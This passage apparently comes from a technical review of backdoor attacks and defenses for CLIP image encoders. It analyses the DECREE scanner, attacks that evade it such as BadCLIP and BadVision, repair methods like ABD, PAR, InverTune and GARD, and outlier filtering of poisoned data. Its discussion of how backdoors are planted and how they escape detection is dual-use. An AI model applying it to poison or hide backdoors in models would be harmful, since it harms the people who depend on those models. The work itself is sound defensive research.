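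Feng and colleagues concluded that attacks with whole-image triggers hardly ever succeed on pretrained encoders. When they put WaNet's trigger into BadEncoder, the ASR was 10.23% on a ten-class task, about chance level. A trigger that differs from image to image did no better, at 10.02%. But in *Backdoor Unlearning*, where the attacker trained on poisoned image-caption pairs, WaNet reached an ASR of 93.12% on the smaller CLIP transformer and 99.80% on the larger one. The low ASRs that Feng and colleagues measured are therefore specific to the way BadEncoder plants the backdoor.

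DECREE can find a pattern that has little to do with the attacker's trigger. This happened with SIG, another whole-image attack, which uses faint stripes as its trigger. On the smaller transformer, SIG made the model label 99.01% of triggered images as bananas. *Backdoor Unlearning* then used DECREE to recover a trigger from this model and stamped it on clean images. The model labelled them all "television", and so did the original CLIP model, which had no backdoor. DECREE had found a pattern to which CLIP already responded strongly. The researchers identified "banana" as the target only by comparing the two models' scores for every class and looking for the largest shift.

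### Several captions as the target

DECREE missed three backdoored encoders in its main test, all of them CLIP encoders with captions as the target. Feng and colleagues suggested that when there are several target captions, the embeddings of triggered images can form several clusters.

Suppose half of the triggered images gather at one point and half at another, and the two points have a cosine similarity of c. Pairs within a group have a similarity of 1 and pairs across groups c, so the mean over all pairs is (1 + c)/2. DECREE requires a mean above 0.99, so c must be above 0.98, meaning the two points are within about 11 degrees of each other. If c were 0.9, the mean would be only 0.95. The attacker's own trigger would then fail DECREE's test, and the search would have to cover more of the image.

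This shows that the explanation is possible, but not that the missed encoders had several such points. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) later reproduced the caption attack of Carlini and Terzis, and in that test DECREE did catch the encoder with a caption target, with a PL1-norm of 0.054. BadEncoder, which targets a single picture, got the same score.

### What it costs to evade the scan

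An attacker who knows about DECREE can try to keep triggered images from having similar embeddings. Feng and colleagues tested this by training an encoder to respond to the trigger while putting increasing pressure on it to give triggered images different embeddings. Each row below is an average over ten encoders. Accuracy and ASR are for a classifier of everyday objects built on the encoder.

| Pressure to keep triggered images apart | PL1-norm | ASR | Accuracy | DECREE's verdict at the mean score |
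|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 99.73% | 76.22% | Backdoored |
| Low | 0.084 | 93.60% | 72.95% | Backdoored |
| Medium | 0.140 | 69.90% | 72.48% | Clean |
| High | 0.276 | 31.00% | 72.08% | Clean |

(The main text of the paper names a picture of the digit one as the target, while the appendix names a truck. The truck must be right, because the classification task includes trucks but no digits.)

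Evading detection conflicts with keeping a high attack success rate (ASR), because triggered images that are all close to the target are also close to one another. Feng and colleagues conclude that doing both is quite difficult.

The table supports a weaker claim. The mean score crosses 0.1 between the low and medium settings, and linear interpolation puts the crossing at an ASR of about 87%. The drop to 69.90% is therefore partly a result of which settings the researchers tried. An ASR of 70% may also be enough for an attacker who can try more than once. If attempts on different pictures succeed independently, two attempts give a 91% chance that at least one works.

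All these encoders were ResNet-18s, small networks trained here on the 32 × 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10. A larger network might be able to evade detection with a smaller loss of ASR. The experiment also covers only one form of evasion, in which the attacker keeps an ordinary patch and pushes the embeddings of triggered images apart. Other forms may reduce ASR less, and two later attacks avoided detection with almost no loss of ASR.

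### BadCLIP

BadCLIP's trigger meets all of DECREE's stated assumptions. It is a fixed 16 × 16 patch that covers 0.5% of the image and works on images of any class. Liang and colleagues planted the backdoor in OpenAI's public CLIP model by training it further on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack success rate was 98.81%, just short of the 99% that Feng and colleagues expect. Zero-shot accuracy fell only from 59.69% to 58.60%.

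They then ran DECREE on the original model and on five backdoored versions. TrojanVQA, one of the attacks they used for comparison, comes from research on models that answer questions about images. The last column is calculated from the L1 norms.

| Model | L1 norm of inverted trigger | PL1-norm | Share of the clean model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CLIP | 25,205 | 0.167 | 100% |
| TrojanVQA | 2,599 | 0.017 | 10% |
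| Blended | 7,186 | 0.048 | 29% |
| BadEncoder | 8,060 | 0.054 | 32% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 8,193 | 0.054 | 33% |
| BadCLIP | 20,507 | 0.136 | 81% |

The four older attacks are all well below the threshold, and BadCLIP is above it. The inverted triggers for the older attacks also tend to cluster in one part of the image, while the one for BadCLIP spreads evenly across it, as it does for the clean model.

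Liang and colleagues attribute this to how little training had to change the model's weights, since they chose a patch that the original CLIP model already placed near the target. If so, their attack leaves the encoder less sensitive to other patterns than older attacks do, so DECREE's search has fewer shortcuts to find.

It is unclear why the search needs so much of the image when a patch of 256 pixels is enough for the attacker. The real patch may not bring the mean similarity above 0.99, in which case it is not a solution to DECREE's optimisation problem. Or the patch may meet the condition but the search fails to find it. Any trigger that DECREE finds shows only that the smallest one is no larger, so a high score can mean that the optimisation got stuck. Stamping the real patch on clean images and measuring their similarity would show which explanation is right, and so whether developers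 should relax the 0.99 condition or improve the search.

This result comes from one backdoored model and one clean one. *Backdoor Unlearning* planted BadCLIP in two vision transformers, with an ASR of 99.97% on the larger, but cited Liang and colleagues' finding instead of running DECREE on either model. BadCLIP's DECREE score on a vision transformer is therefore still unknown. The attack is also hard to remove by further training on clean data.

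### Encoders inside larger systems

Liu and Zhang tested a different attack, BadVision, on two encoders that other developers use in systems for describing images and answering questions about them. The encoders were CLIP ViT-L-336px, the transformer LLaVA uses, and EVA ViT-G/14, a larger transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images. BadVision's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

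BadVision's ASR was 100% with the CLIP encoder and 98% to 99% with EVA, on images from five datasets. DECREE scored the two backdoored encoders at 0.220 and 0.498, close to the scores of their clean counterparts. It scored the same encoders below 0.1 when they were backdoored with BadEncoder, so it worked on these architectures but missed BadVision. On images without the trigger, BadVision lowered LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks by an average of only 1.4 points.

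These results suggest that a backdoor can escape DECREE without becoming weak. In the test by Feng and colleagues, a mean score of 0.276 came with an ASR of 31%, but BadVision combined a score close to the clean encoder's with an ASR of nearly 100%. The encoders and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results show that the trade-off on small ResNets does not always hold.

The score of 0.498 is also too high for the original definition, under which no trigger can score above one third. Liu and Zhang must have measured the trigger in another way, perhaps by counting each colour channel separately. If so, their scores are three times as high as the original formula would give, and the 0.220 for CLIP would become 0.073, which is below the threshold.

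Even then, DECREE would not distinguish the backdoored encoder from the clean one, because the clean encoder's score would shrink by the same factor and DECREE would flag it too. How close the two scores are is better evidence that DECREE missed the backdoor than whether they fall above or below 0.1.

### Why a threshold of 0.1 may not carry over

Feng and colleagues defend the threshold with results from backdoored encoders, where real triggers covering up to about 20% of the image all led to PL1-norms below 0.05. They argue that an attacker would not use a larger trigger because people would notice it. This argument is reasonable for patches, but it does not apply to faint patterns, which can cover the whole image without being obvious.

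The argument also leaves out clean encoders, whose scores determine how many false alarms a threshold causes. Both false alarms in the main test came from the 30 clean ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and none came from the 45 larger networks trained on the same data. With so few cases this may be chance, but we would expect this pattern if clean scores depend on the architecture.

Backdoored encoders can also score only slightly below DECREE's threshold. Those with green or purple patch triggers had mean scores just above 0.08. If a different architecture raised all scores by a quarter, DECREE would classify them as clean.

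There are several reasons to expect such shifts:

- Encoders differ in how similar they find unrelated pictures to begin with. Liu and Zhang compared a target picture with thousands of ordinary photographs and found an average similarity of 0.120 in one clean CLIP transformer (ViT-B/16) and 0.232 in another (ViT-B/32). DECREE has to raise the similarity to 0.99 from whatever level the encoder starts at.
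- The same patch takes up a smaller share of a larger image. A 10 × 10 patch covers 9.8% of a 32 × 32 image but only 0.2% of a 224 × 224 one. Dividing by the image size puts the scores on a common scale, but it does not ensure that clean encoders need the same share at every size.
- The optimisation settings affect how small a trigger the search finds. *Backdoor Unlearning* changed the learning-rate schedule in all its scans and reduced the batch size for the larger transformer.

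A higher threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 0.15 would separate BadCLIP (0.136) from the clean model that Liang and colleagues scanned (0.167), but it would also flag the clean ViT-B/32 in *Backdoor Unlearning* (0.147) as backdoored. The two studies are fairly comparable because, apart from the changed settings, *Backdoor Unlearning* used the DECREE code that Liang and colleagues had released.

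The original results show a slight sign of the same difficulty. DECREE's AUC was slightly lower for all 444 encoders together (0.998) than for CIFAR-10 encoders (0.999), ImageNet encoders (1.000) or CLIP encoders (1.000) separately. The difference is tiny because most attacks in that test left a large gap between clean and backdoored encoders. When the gap is as small as BadCLIP's, a shift between architectures can be larger than the gap.

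A defender would do better to scan several clean encoders of the same design, with the same code and settings, and measure how much their scores vary. Otherwise the defender cannot tell whether BadCLIP's score, at 81% of the clean score, is suspicious or ordinary variation. For large models, several independently trained encoders of the same design may not exist.

### Other scanners and the limits of scanning

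A newer scanner, *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), also recovers triggers by optimisation, but it identifies the target class as well. It is mainly for CLIP models adapted by prompt tuning, where part of the text input is learned instead of written by hand. In an additional test, *CLIP-Inspector* examined models whose image encoder itself had been poisoned with Blended triggers, using random noise (99.7% ASR), a triangle pattern (86.1%) and written text (94.7%). It separated the poisoned models from clean ones without changing its settings. This is encouraging, particularly for the triangle, whose ASR is well below the level DECREE assumes. But DECREE also catches Blended triggers in CLIP, so the test does not show whether CLIP-Inspector would find the attacks that DECREE misses.

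Jin and colleagues show that some backdoors stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model, so a scan before fine-tuning may reveal little about the model that people eventually use. They report that CLIP-Inspector can detect their attack and repair the model, but only for CLIP models.

No scanner can be expected to find every possible backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can construct backdoors that no efficient method can detect. The proof concerns specially constructed backdoors. It does not imply that ordinary ones, such as a patch learned from poisoned pairs, are undetectable, or that a better search could not find BadCLIP and BadVision.

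## Adversarial Backdoor Defense: repairing a CLIP model presumed to be poisoned

A defender who cannot tell whether a CLIP model has a backdoor can assume that it does and train the model further to remove it. The preprint *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (Kuang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a repair, ABD. ABD uses adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered by optimisation to make a model err.

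Adversarial Backdoor Defense is based on the idea that a poisoned model gives adversarial examples embeddings similar to those of triggered images. If so, a defender who does not know the trigger can use adversarial examples instead. Training the model on them with the correct captions should also weaken the backdoor.

### Making substitutes for triggered images

ABD makes its adversarial examples with AdvCLIP, an earlier method for attacking CLIP models. AdvCLIP produces a single perturbation r that misleads the model when added to almost any image. As Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, summarise it, the method keeps r small and maximises

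$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{k\neq y}\cos\big(E_I(x+r),E_T(t_k)\big)-\cos\big(E_I(x+r),E_T(t_y)\big)\right]$$

E_I and E_T are the image and text encoders, t_y is the caption of the image's true class, and t_k is the caption of another class. The objective increases as the perturbed image moves away from the correct caption and towards whichever wrong caption is easiest to reach. In a backdoored model, that is probably the caption of the attack's target class, because the attacker has already trained the model to move images towards it.

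Kuang and colleagues add a backdoor loss, which they intend to make the perturbation more like the trigger:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(x,x_{\text{bd}})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(x,x_i)/\tau\big)}$$

Here x is an image's embedding from a "normal" model's encoder, x_bd is the same image's embedding from the poisoned encoder, and τ is a temperature, as in CLIP's own loss. The paper does not define the x_i, but in losses of this form they are the embeddings of the other candidates. The loss falls as x and x_bd become more similar relative to those candidates.

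The perturbation does not appear in this equation, and the paper does not make clear whether the image behind x_bd carries the trigger. If it doesn't, the poisoned encoder should treat the image much as a clean encoder would, which leaves little backdoor behaviour to imitate. But the defender could only include the trigger by already knowing it. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) states that the method assumes knowledge of the trigger and calls this unrealistic.

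The whole repair has three steps:

1. Train AdvCLIP with the added loss on 250,000 pairs from CC3M for 20 epochs (passes through the data). The batch size is 16 and the perturbation's magnitude is 0.03, in a unit the paper does not define.
2. Add the perturbation to the images, and alter the captions by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, swapping or deleting words at random.
3. Fine-tune the poisoned model on these altered pairs for 10 epochs, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

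Kuang and colleagues report that Adversarial Backdoor Defense took about 14 A100 GPU hours, a figure that seems to cover only the last step. Planting each backdoor took about 8 hours on the same measure.

### How similar are adversarial and triggered images?

As evidence for their idea, Kuang and colleagues report five similarity scores between images and captions in a poisoned model. The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

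| Image | Caption | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 25.02 |
| Triggered | Attack target | 28.49 |
| Adversarial | Original | 19.82 |
| Adversarial | Attack target | 16.04 |
| Adversarial | Unrelated | 5.04 |

The adversarial images are much closer to the target's caption than to an unrelated one, which suggests that the perturbation moves them towards the target. However, the paper does not report how close unaltered images are to the target's caption, so we cannot tell how much of the 16.04 comes from the perturbation. It also does not include a comparison with a clean model. The adversarial images are still closer to their own captions than to the target's, so they do not behave like images with a working trigger.

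A more basic problem is that all five figures compare images with captions. Testing the claim that adversarial images resemble triggered images requires comparing the two kinds of image with each other.

Sun and colleagues did this for a model with a BadCLIP backdoor and "mushroom" as the target. When they plotted the image embeddings in two dimensions, the adversarial and triggered images formed separate clusters. Yet both kinds matched the mushroom caption. For images of nine other classes, on the same scale as above, the similarities were:

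| Image | With the mushroom caption | With the caption of its own class |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 23.2 to 24.3 | 7.8 to 13.8 |
| Adversarial | 20.7 to 22.3 | 5.2 to 11.0 |

The two findings are compatible. A cosine similarity of 0.24 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, and two vectors can both lie at that angle to a caption while pointing in very different directions. An adversarial perturbation can therefore reveal the attack target without reproducing the trigger's effect on the embedding. This helps a defender identify the target, but it weakens the reasoning behind ABD.

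### Results against CleanCLIP and RoCLIP

Kuang and colleagues tested ABD on CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They had backdoored these models by further training them on 500,000 CC3M pairs, 0.3% of which were poisoned. The table gives ASR and CA on ImageNet, in percent.

| Attack | Measure | Poisoned model | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ASR | 96.51 | 80.75 | 14.02 | 5.36 |
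| BadNets | CA | 58.69 | 46.60 | 55.85 | 53.47 |
| Blended | ASR | 50.28 | 26.96 | 18.25 | 7.73 |
| Blended | CA | 58.48 | 44.55 | 55.53 | 53.29 |
| BadCLIP | ASR | 98.98 | 89.97 | 89.60 | 35.96 |
| BadCLIP | CA | 58.62 | 46.47 | 53.98 | 53.40 |

ABD has the lowest ASR for every attack, and its advantage is largest against BadCLIP, which CleanCLIP barely weakens. But after the repair, more than a third of the images with BadCLIP's trigger are still classified as the target class. ABD also lowers clean accuracy by an average of 5.21 points. The paper's text gives 4.91, which does not match its table.

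CleanCLIP is the more informative baseline. The term it adds to CLIP's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{\langle I_n,\tilde I_n\rangle}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle I_n,\tilde I_k\rangle}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle T_n,\tilde T_n\rangle}}{\sum_{k}e^{\langle T_n,\tilde T_k\rangle}}\right)$$

I_n and T_n are the embeddings of an image and its caption, and a tilde marks the embedding of an altered copy. Because the term does not compare images with captions, it pushes the image encoder to group images by what they show, regardless of any caption an attacker has linked to a patch. The altered images are made with a fixed set of ordinary edits, such as colour changes. ABD instead uses adversarial perturbations and trains on the altered pairs with CLIP's usual matching task.

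RoCLIP was at a disadvantage in this test because it is designed for training a model from scratch on data that may contain poison. At regular intervals, it matches altered images with similar captions from a pool instead of their own, so a poisoned image is paired less often with its false caption. Singh and colleagues adapted RoCLIP to fine-tuning and also found a large loss of accuracy, to about 47% or 48%. They left it out of their later tests, partly because it is designed for training from scratch.

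### What lowers the ASR

Kuang and colleagues also ran parts of the method separately, which makes it possible to see what each part contributes. These are averages over the three attacks, calculated from their results:

| Training | Mean CA | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 58.60% | 81.92% |
| Plain fine-tuning on clean pairs | 53.42% | 64.86% |
| With AdvCLIP's original perturbation | 53.54% | 32.39% |
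| With the backdoor loss as well | 53.69% | 24.89% |
| With altered captions as well (full ABD) | 53.39% | 16.35% |

Almost all of the lost accuracy comes from plain fine-tuning. CC3M's captions are presumably worse training data than CLIP's original set, and the adversarial images do no further harm. CleanCLIP kept more accuracy than plain fine-tuning, averaging about 55%, so its runs may have used gentler settings. Kuang and colleagues give fine-tuning settings only for their own method. Some of the difference between ABD and CleanCLIP could therefore come from the settings rather than the type of image alteration.

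The adversarial images account for about 40 points of the 65.6-point fall in ASR. AdvCLIP's original perturbation produced most of that reduction without the backdoor loss, which is the part of ABD designed to imitate the trigger. Adding the backdoor loss lowered ASR by only another 7.5 points on average. It helped least against BadCLIP, the attack that is hardest to remove, where it added 2.3 points.

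An alternative explanation is that training on perturbed images makes the encoder less sensitive to small changes of any kind. Kuang and colleagues do not report a test with perturbations optimised on a clean model, which could have checked this. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this explanation in *GARD*, where general robustness removed some backdoors but not others. They applied ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist the small perturbations that harm it most, to backdoored ResNet-50 CLIP models. This nearly eliminated Blended (0.01% ASR) but left BadNets at 54.03% and BadCLIP at 76.58%.

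### The "normal" encoder and other assumptions

ABD assumes that the model is poisoned and that the defender has clean image-caption pairs. The backdoor loss also requires the encoder of a normal model, and the paper does not explain where a defender would get one. The researchers had one for their experiments because they made the poisoned models themselves from public CLIP weights.

By contrast, someone who downloads a suspect model usually wouldn't need it if they had a trusted encoder. Repair makes sense only if the suspect model can do something the trusted one cannot, for instance because someone has specialised it for medical images. But fine-tuning on 250,000 general web pairs might damage that ability, and the ImageNet tests would not detect the damage.

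The simplest solution is to leave out the backdoor loss. Judging by the ablation, this would raise the remaining ASR by several points on average, but the defense would be much more practical because the defender would need only the suspect model and clean pairs.

Kuang and colleagues report no test on an unpoisoned model. A clean model would probably lose about five points of accuracy too, since plain fine-tuning causes nearly all of the loss. A defender who repaired every downloaded model would lose this accuracy each time.

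### Why ABD is not a detection method

Huang and colleagues list ABD alongside DECREE under "model detection", but ABD does not calculate a score for the model, set a threshold or classify it as backdoored or clean.

Huang and colleagues also note that after detecting a backdoored model, the user still needs a removal technique to make it safe. ABD is such a technique. It is "model-level" only in that it acts on a model instead of on training data. CleanCLIP does too, but Huang and colleagues list it under robust training. Wang, Cai and colleagues more accurately classify DECREE as a detection method and ABD as a method that repairs a model after training.

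It is understandable to mistake ABD for a detection method, because the phenomenon behind it could be used for detection. If adversarial perturbations in a backdoored model push images towards one class, a defender can identify that class.

### Identifying the target before the repair

InverTune, the method of Sun and colleagues, does this as the first of three steps. It builds a universal perturbation for the suspect model, adds it to clean images, and picks the class whose share of the predictions grows most:

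$$y_t=\arg\max_{y}\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

In a model backdoored to see mushrooms, the share of "mushroom" rose by 97.23 percentage points. The runner-up was "agaric", another fungus, with 2.13.

The second step is trigger inversion for this class. InverTune searches for a mask and pattern that move images towards the target's caption, with penalties for visible changes, mask size and moving the embedding further than necessary. Unlike DECREE, it optimises towards a specified caption. The recovered triggers had an ASR of 76% to 91%, not far below that of the original triggers.

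In the third step, InverTune finds the neurons whose activity changes most when the recovered trigger is present. It then fine-tunes only those neurons so that they respond the same way with and without the trigger. A single batch of 64 clean images is enough for this step, although the whole method uses 50,000.

InverTune reduced the ASR of six attacks on ResNet-50 models to about 1% or less. For BadCLIP, ASR fell from 98.36% to 0.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. Sun and colleagues also tried tuning the model directly on the universal perturbation, without trigger inversion, which is close to ABD's approach. The mean ASR was then 53.21%, compared with 0.13% for the full method. (The main results give the full method a mean of 0.34%, because the figures for two attacks differ.) This supports the view that adversarial perturbations are poor copies of triggers, but the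 experiment did not test ABD itself, which fine-tunes on 250,000 pairs instead of adjusting a few neurons.

Sun and colleagues describe ABD's performance as "far from satisfactory", and add in their 2025 preprint that it struggles to maintain clean accuracy. But they did not include ABD in their main comparison, and neither did Singh and colleagues or Wang, Cai and colleagues. The published evidence about ABD's performance therefore comes from its own paper.

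InverTune repairs a model and identifies a likely target, but it does not establish whether the model is backdoored, because its formula picks a class even in a clean model. Detection would require a threshold for how large the increase must be, and a large increase can be misleading. When Wang, Cai and colleagues replaced BadCLIP's patch with a whole-image trigger and kept "banana" as the target, InverTune's local patch made the model label 72.95% of images "screen". This resembles the "television" pattern that DECREE recovered from a model with a SIG backdoor. That pattern also worked on the original CLIP.

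Because InverTune had the wrong target, it reduced the ASR only from 93.77% to 72.62%. When the researchers gave it the correct target, the ASR fell to 3.45%. On BadVision, another whole-image attack, InverTune misidentified the target "mushroom" as "maraca" and left an ASR of 55.70%.

*CLIP-Inspector* combines detection and repair. It gives each class an anomaly score and decides whether the model is backdoored. To repair the model, it adds the perturbation recovered for the highest-scoring class to clean labelled images and fine-tunes the model to give the true labels. This reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. The fine-tuning follows the same principle as ABD, with a perturbation aimed at a specific suspected target.

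### Repairs that work only for some triggers

A repair that trains on altered images may fail when the trigger looks unlike the alterations. Singh and colleagues showed this with CleanCLIP by replacing the random noise in two standard triggers with coloured stripes. On ResNet-50 models, CleanCLIP cut the ASR to 14.5% for a noise patch but only to 62.3% for a striped one. For Blended triggers, the ASR was 19.5% with noise and 61.8% with stripes. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's image edits worked against the striped Blended trigger, but not against one made of overlaid text. Kuang and colleagues did not test ABD against such triggers.

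The alternative that Singh and colleagues propose, Perturb and Recover (PAR), does not try to imitate triggers at all. It changes the model's embeddings as a whole while training on clean pairs to keep images and captions matched. The loss is CLIP's usual loss minus a term that grows with the distance between the new embeddings and the poisoned model's. For images, this distance is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert I_n-I_n^{P}\rVert^2=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos(I_n,I_n^{P})$$

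where I_n^P is the poisoned model's embedding of the same image. Captions have a matching term. Each term switches off once S exceeds 2.15, which corresponds to a mean cosine similarity of −0.075. The new embeddings are then roughly perpendicular to the old ones, so a classifier trained on the old encoder would presumably need retraining.

This loss does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Rotating all image and caption embeddings together would satisfy the distance condition and leave every match intact, including the one between the trigger and the target. The case for PAR is therefore empirical. It reduced the ASR to 0.1% for the striped Blended trigger and to 18.1% for overlaid text, with about the same clean accuracy as CleanCLIP. The ASR for the striped patch was still 42.4%. PAR repairs a model but does not determine whether it is backdoored.

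GARD, which also repairs without detecting, returns to adversarial examples but uses two kinds. For each clean image, it optimises a faint perturbation over the whole picture and, separately, a 32 × 32 pixel patch in the centre. Both aim to move the image's embedding as far as possible from where it was, without reference to any target. The model then learns to bring the two altered images back to the original embedding. To the usual matching loss, GARD adds the following for each kind of alteration, with a weight of 0.8:

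$$\mathcal{L}_q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[1-\cos\big(E_I(x_n^{q}),\,E_I(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here x_n^q is the altered image, and training treats the embedding of the unaltered image x_n as fixed.

GARD reduced the ASR to below 1% for six attacks, including BadVision, on two types of encoder. The two perturbations cover different backdoors. Without the patch, BadCLIP's ASR stayed at 99.84%, and without the whole-image perturbation, BadVision's stayed at 36.63%. The patch did not need to match BadCLIP's trigger, which has a quarter of the patch's area and is in a corner.

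GARD's clean accuracy on ImageNet is probably overstated, because GARD also trains on labelled ImageNet images. Training on these images without any adversarial part raised the accuracy of one backdoored model from 60.58% to 62.66%. For a test of matching images to captions, GARD trained on CC3M pairs instead, and the clean accuracy of the model with the SIG backdoor fell from 81.12% to 73.45%.

### BadCLIP results differ between studies

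These methods cannot be ranked across papers by BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) after each defense. The table, which gives ASR in percent, shows why.

| Study | Encoder | Before repair | CleanCLIP | PAR | Other repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 98.98 | 89.60 | – | ABD 35.96 |
| Singh and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 30.4 | – |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 98.36 | 75.17 | 17.78 | InverTune 0.49 |
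| Wang, Cai and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 99.38 | 19.97 | 2.50 | InverTune 6.06, GARD 0.03 |
| Singh and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 95.0 | 19.6 | 18.2 | – |
| Sun and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 99.23 | 79.36 | 76.37 | InverTune 0.17 |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 99.94 | 77.48 | 19.59 | InverTune 4.70, GARD 0.82 |

On ResNet-50, BadCLIP's reported success rate after CleanCLIP ranges from 20% to 90% across studies, which differ in their target classes, clean data and training settings. Kuang and colleagues got the worst result for CleanCLIP, so either their BadCLIP models were unusually hard to repair or their CleanCLIP runs were unusually weak. If the models were harder to repair, ABD's 35.96% would be more impressive than it looks next to InverTune's 0.49%. Running ABD on the models from one of the later studies would show which explanation is right.

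The choice of clean data alone can make a large difference. When Wang, Cai and colleagues repaired their ViT-B/32 model with PAR, BadCLIP's ASR was 19.59% after training on 500,000 CC3M pairs, but 99.86% after training on 20,000 ImageNet images. InverTune and GARD, which need less data, did much better with the smaller set.

### How clean the clean data has to be

All these repairs need data that the defender trusts, and collecting 250,000 verified pairs is expensive. Singh and colleagues tried using captions and images from a synthetic dataset instead. On a ViT-B/32 model with the striped patch, PAR reduced the ASR to 15.9% with 250,000 synthetic pairs, compared with 50.1% with the same number of real pairs. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was also lower, at 50.0% instead of 54.4%. Synthetic data is a sensible option for a defender without trusted images, since an attacker who poisoned web pages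 has no access to it.

GARD needs only 20,000 images, but it is very sensitive to poison among them. When Wang, Cai and colleagues added one image with BadCLIP's trigger and the target's label, the ASR after repair rose from 0.82% to 19.03%. Two such images raised it to 68.68%, and twenty raised it to 98.80%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the defender would have no warning that the repair had failed. Singh and colleagues report that PAR still works when a small amount of poisoned data remains in its 250,000 pairs.

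The GARD test is a worst case, because the added images carried the same trigger as the model's backdoor. Such images are unlikely to appear if the clean images come from an unrelated source, but they are a real danger if the defender takes the clean images from the web dataset that poisoned the model. The defender would then have to filter out nearly every poisoned image, since two among 20,000 were enough to undo most of the repair.

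## Local outlier detection: finding poisoned pairs in CC3M

A defender can try to delete poisoned pairs from web data before training a model on it, but there may be only a few hundred among millions. Huang and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on poisoned data places the poisoned images unusually far from other images, so general-purpose outlier detection methods can find them.

Their procedure has five steps:

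1. Train a CLIP model on the untrusted dataset in the ordinary way, which gives it the backdoor.
2. For each training image, draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute the embeddings of all the images and captions in it.
3. Score how isolated the image's embedding is among these reference points.
4. Rank the whole dataset by this score and remove the top of the ranking, which was 10% of the pairs in the main experiment.
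5. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining pairs.

Outlier detection scores an image without comparing it with its own caption, so it can find a poisoned pair whose caption is true, provided the trigger has moved the image's embedding to an unusual place. The filter that Bansal and colleagues tested looked for badly matched pairs and missed nearly all poisoned pairs with true captions.

### Three scores for isolation

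The simplest score is the k-dist, the distance from an image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference points. An image with few others near it has a large k-dist. Huang and colleagues used k = 16.

A large k-dist can also mean that the image belongs to a region where all images are far apart. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing the image with its neighbours:

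$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here q is the embedding being scored and NN_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means q is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a higher score means it is more isolated than they are.

SLOF compares distances, but an outlier is a point in a region of low density, and the relation between distance and density depends on the number of dimensions. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, while doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, derived a score called DAO that takes this into account:

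$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

The exponent is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of the neighbour, which measures how fast the number of points grows with distance from it. A poster by Huang and colleagues gives the estimate they use:

$$\mathrm{LID}(o)=\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\in \mathrm{NN}_k(o)}\log\frac{\mathrm{dist}(o,p)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{-1}$$

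If every LID is 1, DAO and SLOF are the same.

An invented example with k = 3 shows the arithmetic. Suppose a neighbour has its own three nearest neighbours at distances of 0.20, 0.275 and 0.50. The logarithms of 0.40, 0.55 and 1 average −0.505, so the LID is about 2. If all the other neighbours also have a LID of 2, the scores of a clean and a poisoned image might be:

| | Clean image | Poisoned image |
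|---|---|---|
| k-dist of the image | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| k-dist of its three neighbours | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 |
| Ratios | 1.11, 1.00, 0.91 | 2.00, 1.80, 1.50 |
| SLOF | 1.01 | 1.77 |
| DAO | 1.02 | 3.16 |

The exponent barely changes the clean image's score but greatly raises the poisoned image's score. Anderberg and colleagues compared DAO with a nearest-neighbour method, SLOF and the older local outlier factor on more than 800 datasets, and DAO performed significantly better than all three.

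### Isolated or crowded together?

DECREE detects a backdoor by searching for a pattern that makes image embeddings crowd together, yet outlier detection looks for poisoned images whose embeddings have no close neighbours. Both can work because they use different sets of images. DECREE stamps the same pattern on every image, which moves all their embeddings to the same region. Outlier detection compares each image with a random sample of the training data, where hardly any images carry the trigger.

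At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average. The chance that a poisoned image is the only one in its batch is 0.9999²⁰⁴⁷, or about 81%. In that case, its sixteen nearest neighbours are all clean, and they are far away because training has pulled the poisoned image towards the target caption. The few hundred poisoned images may well form a cluster in the full dataset, but a small random sample usually contains at most one of them.

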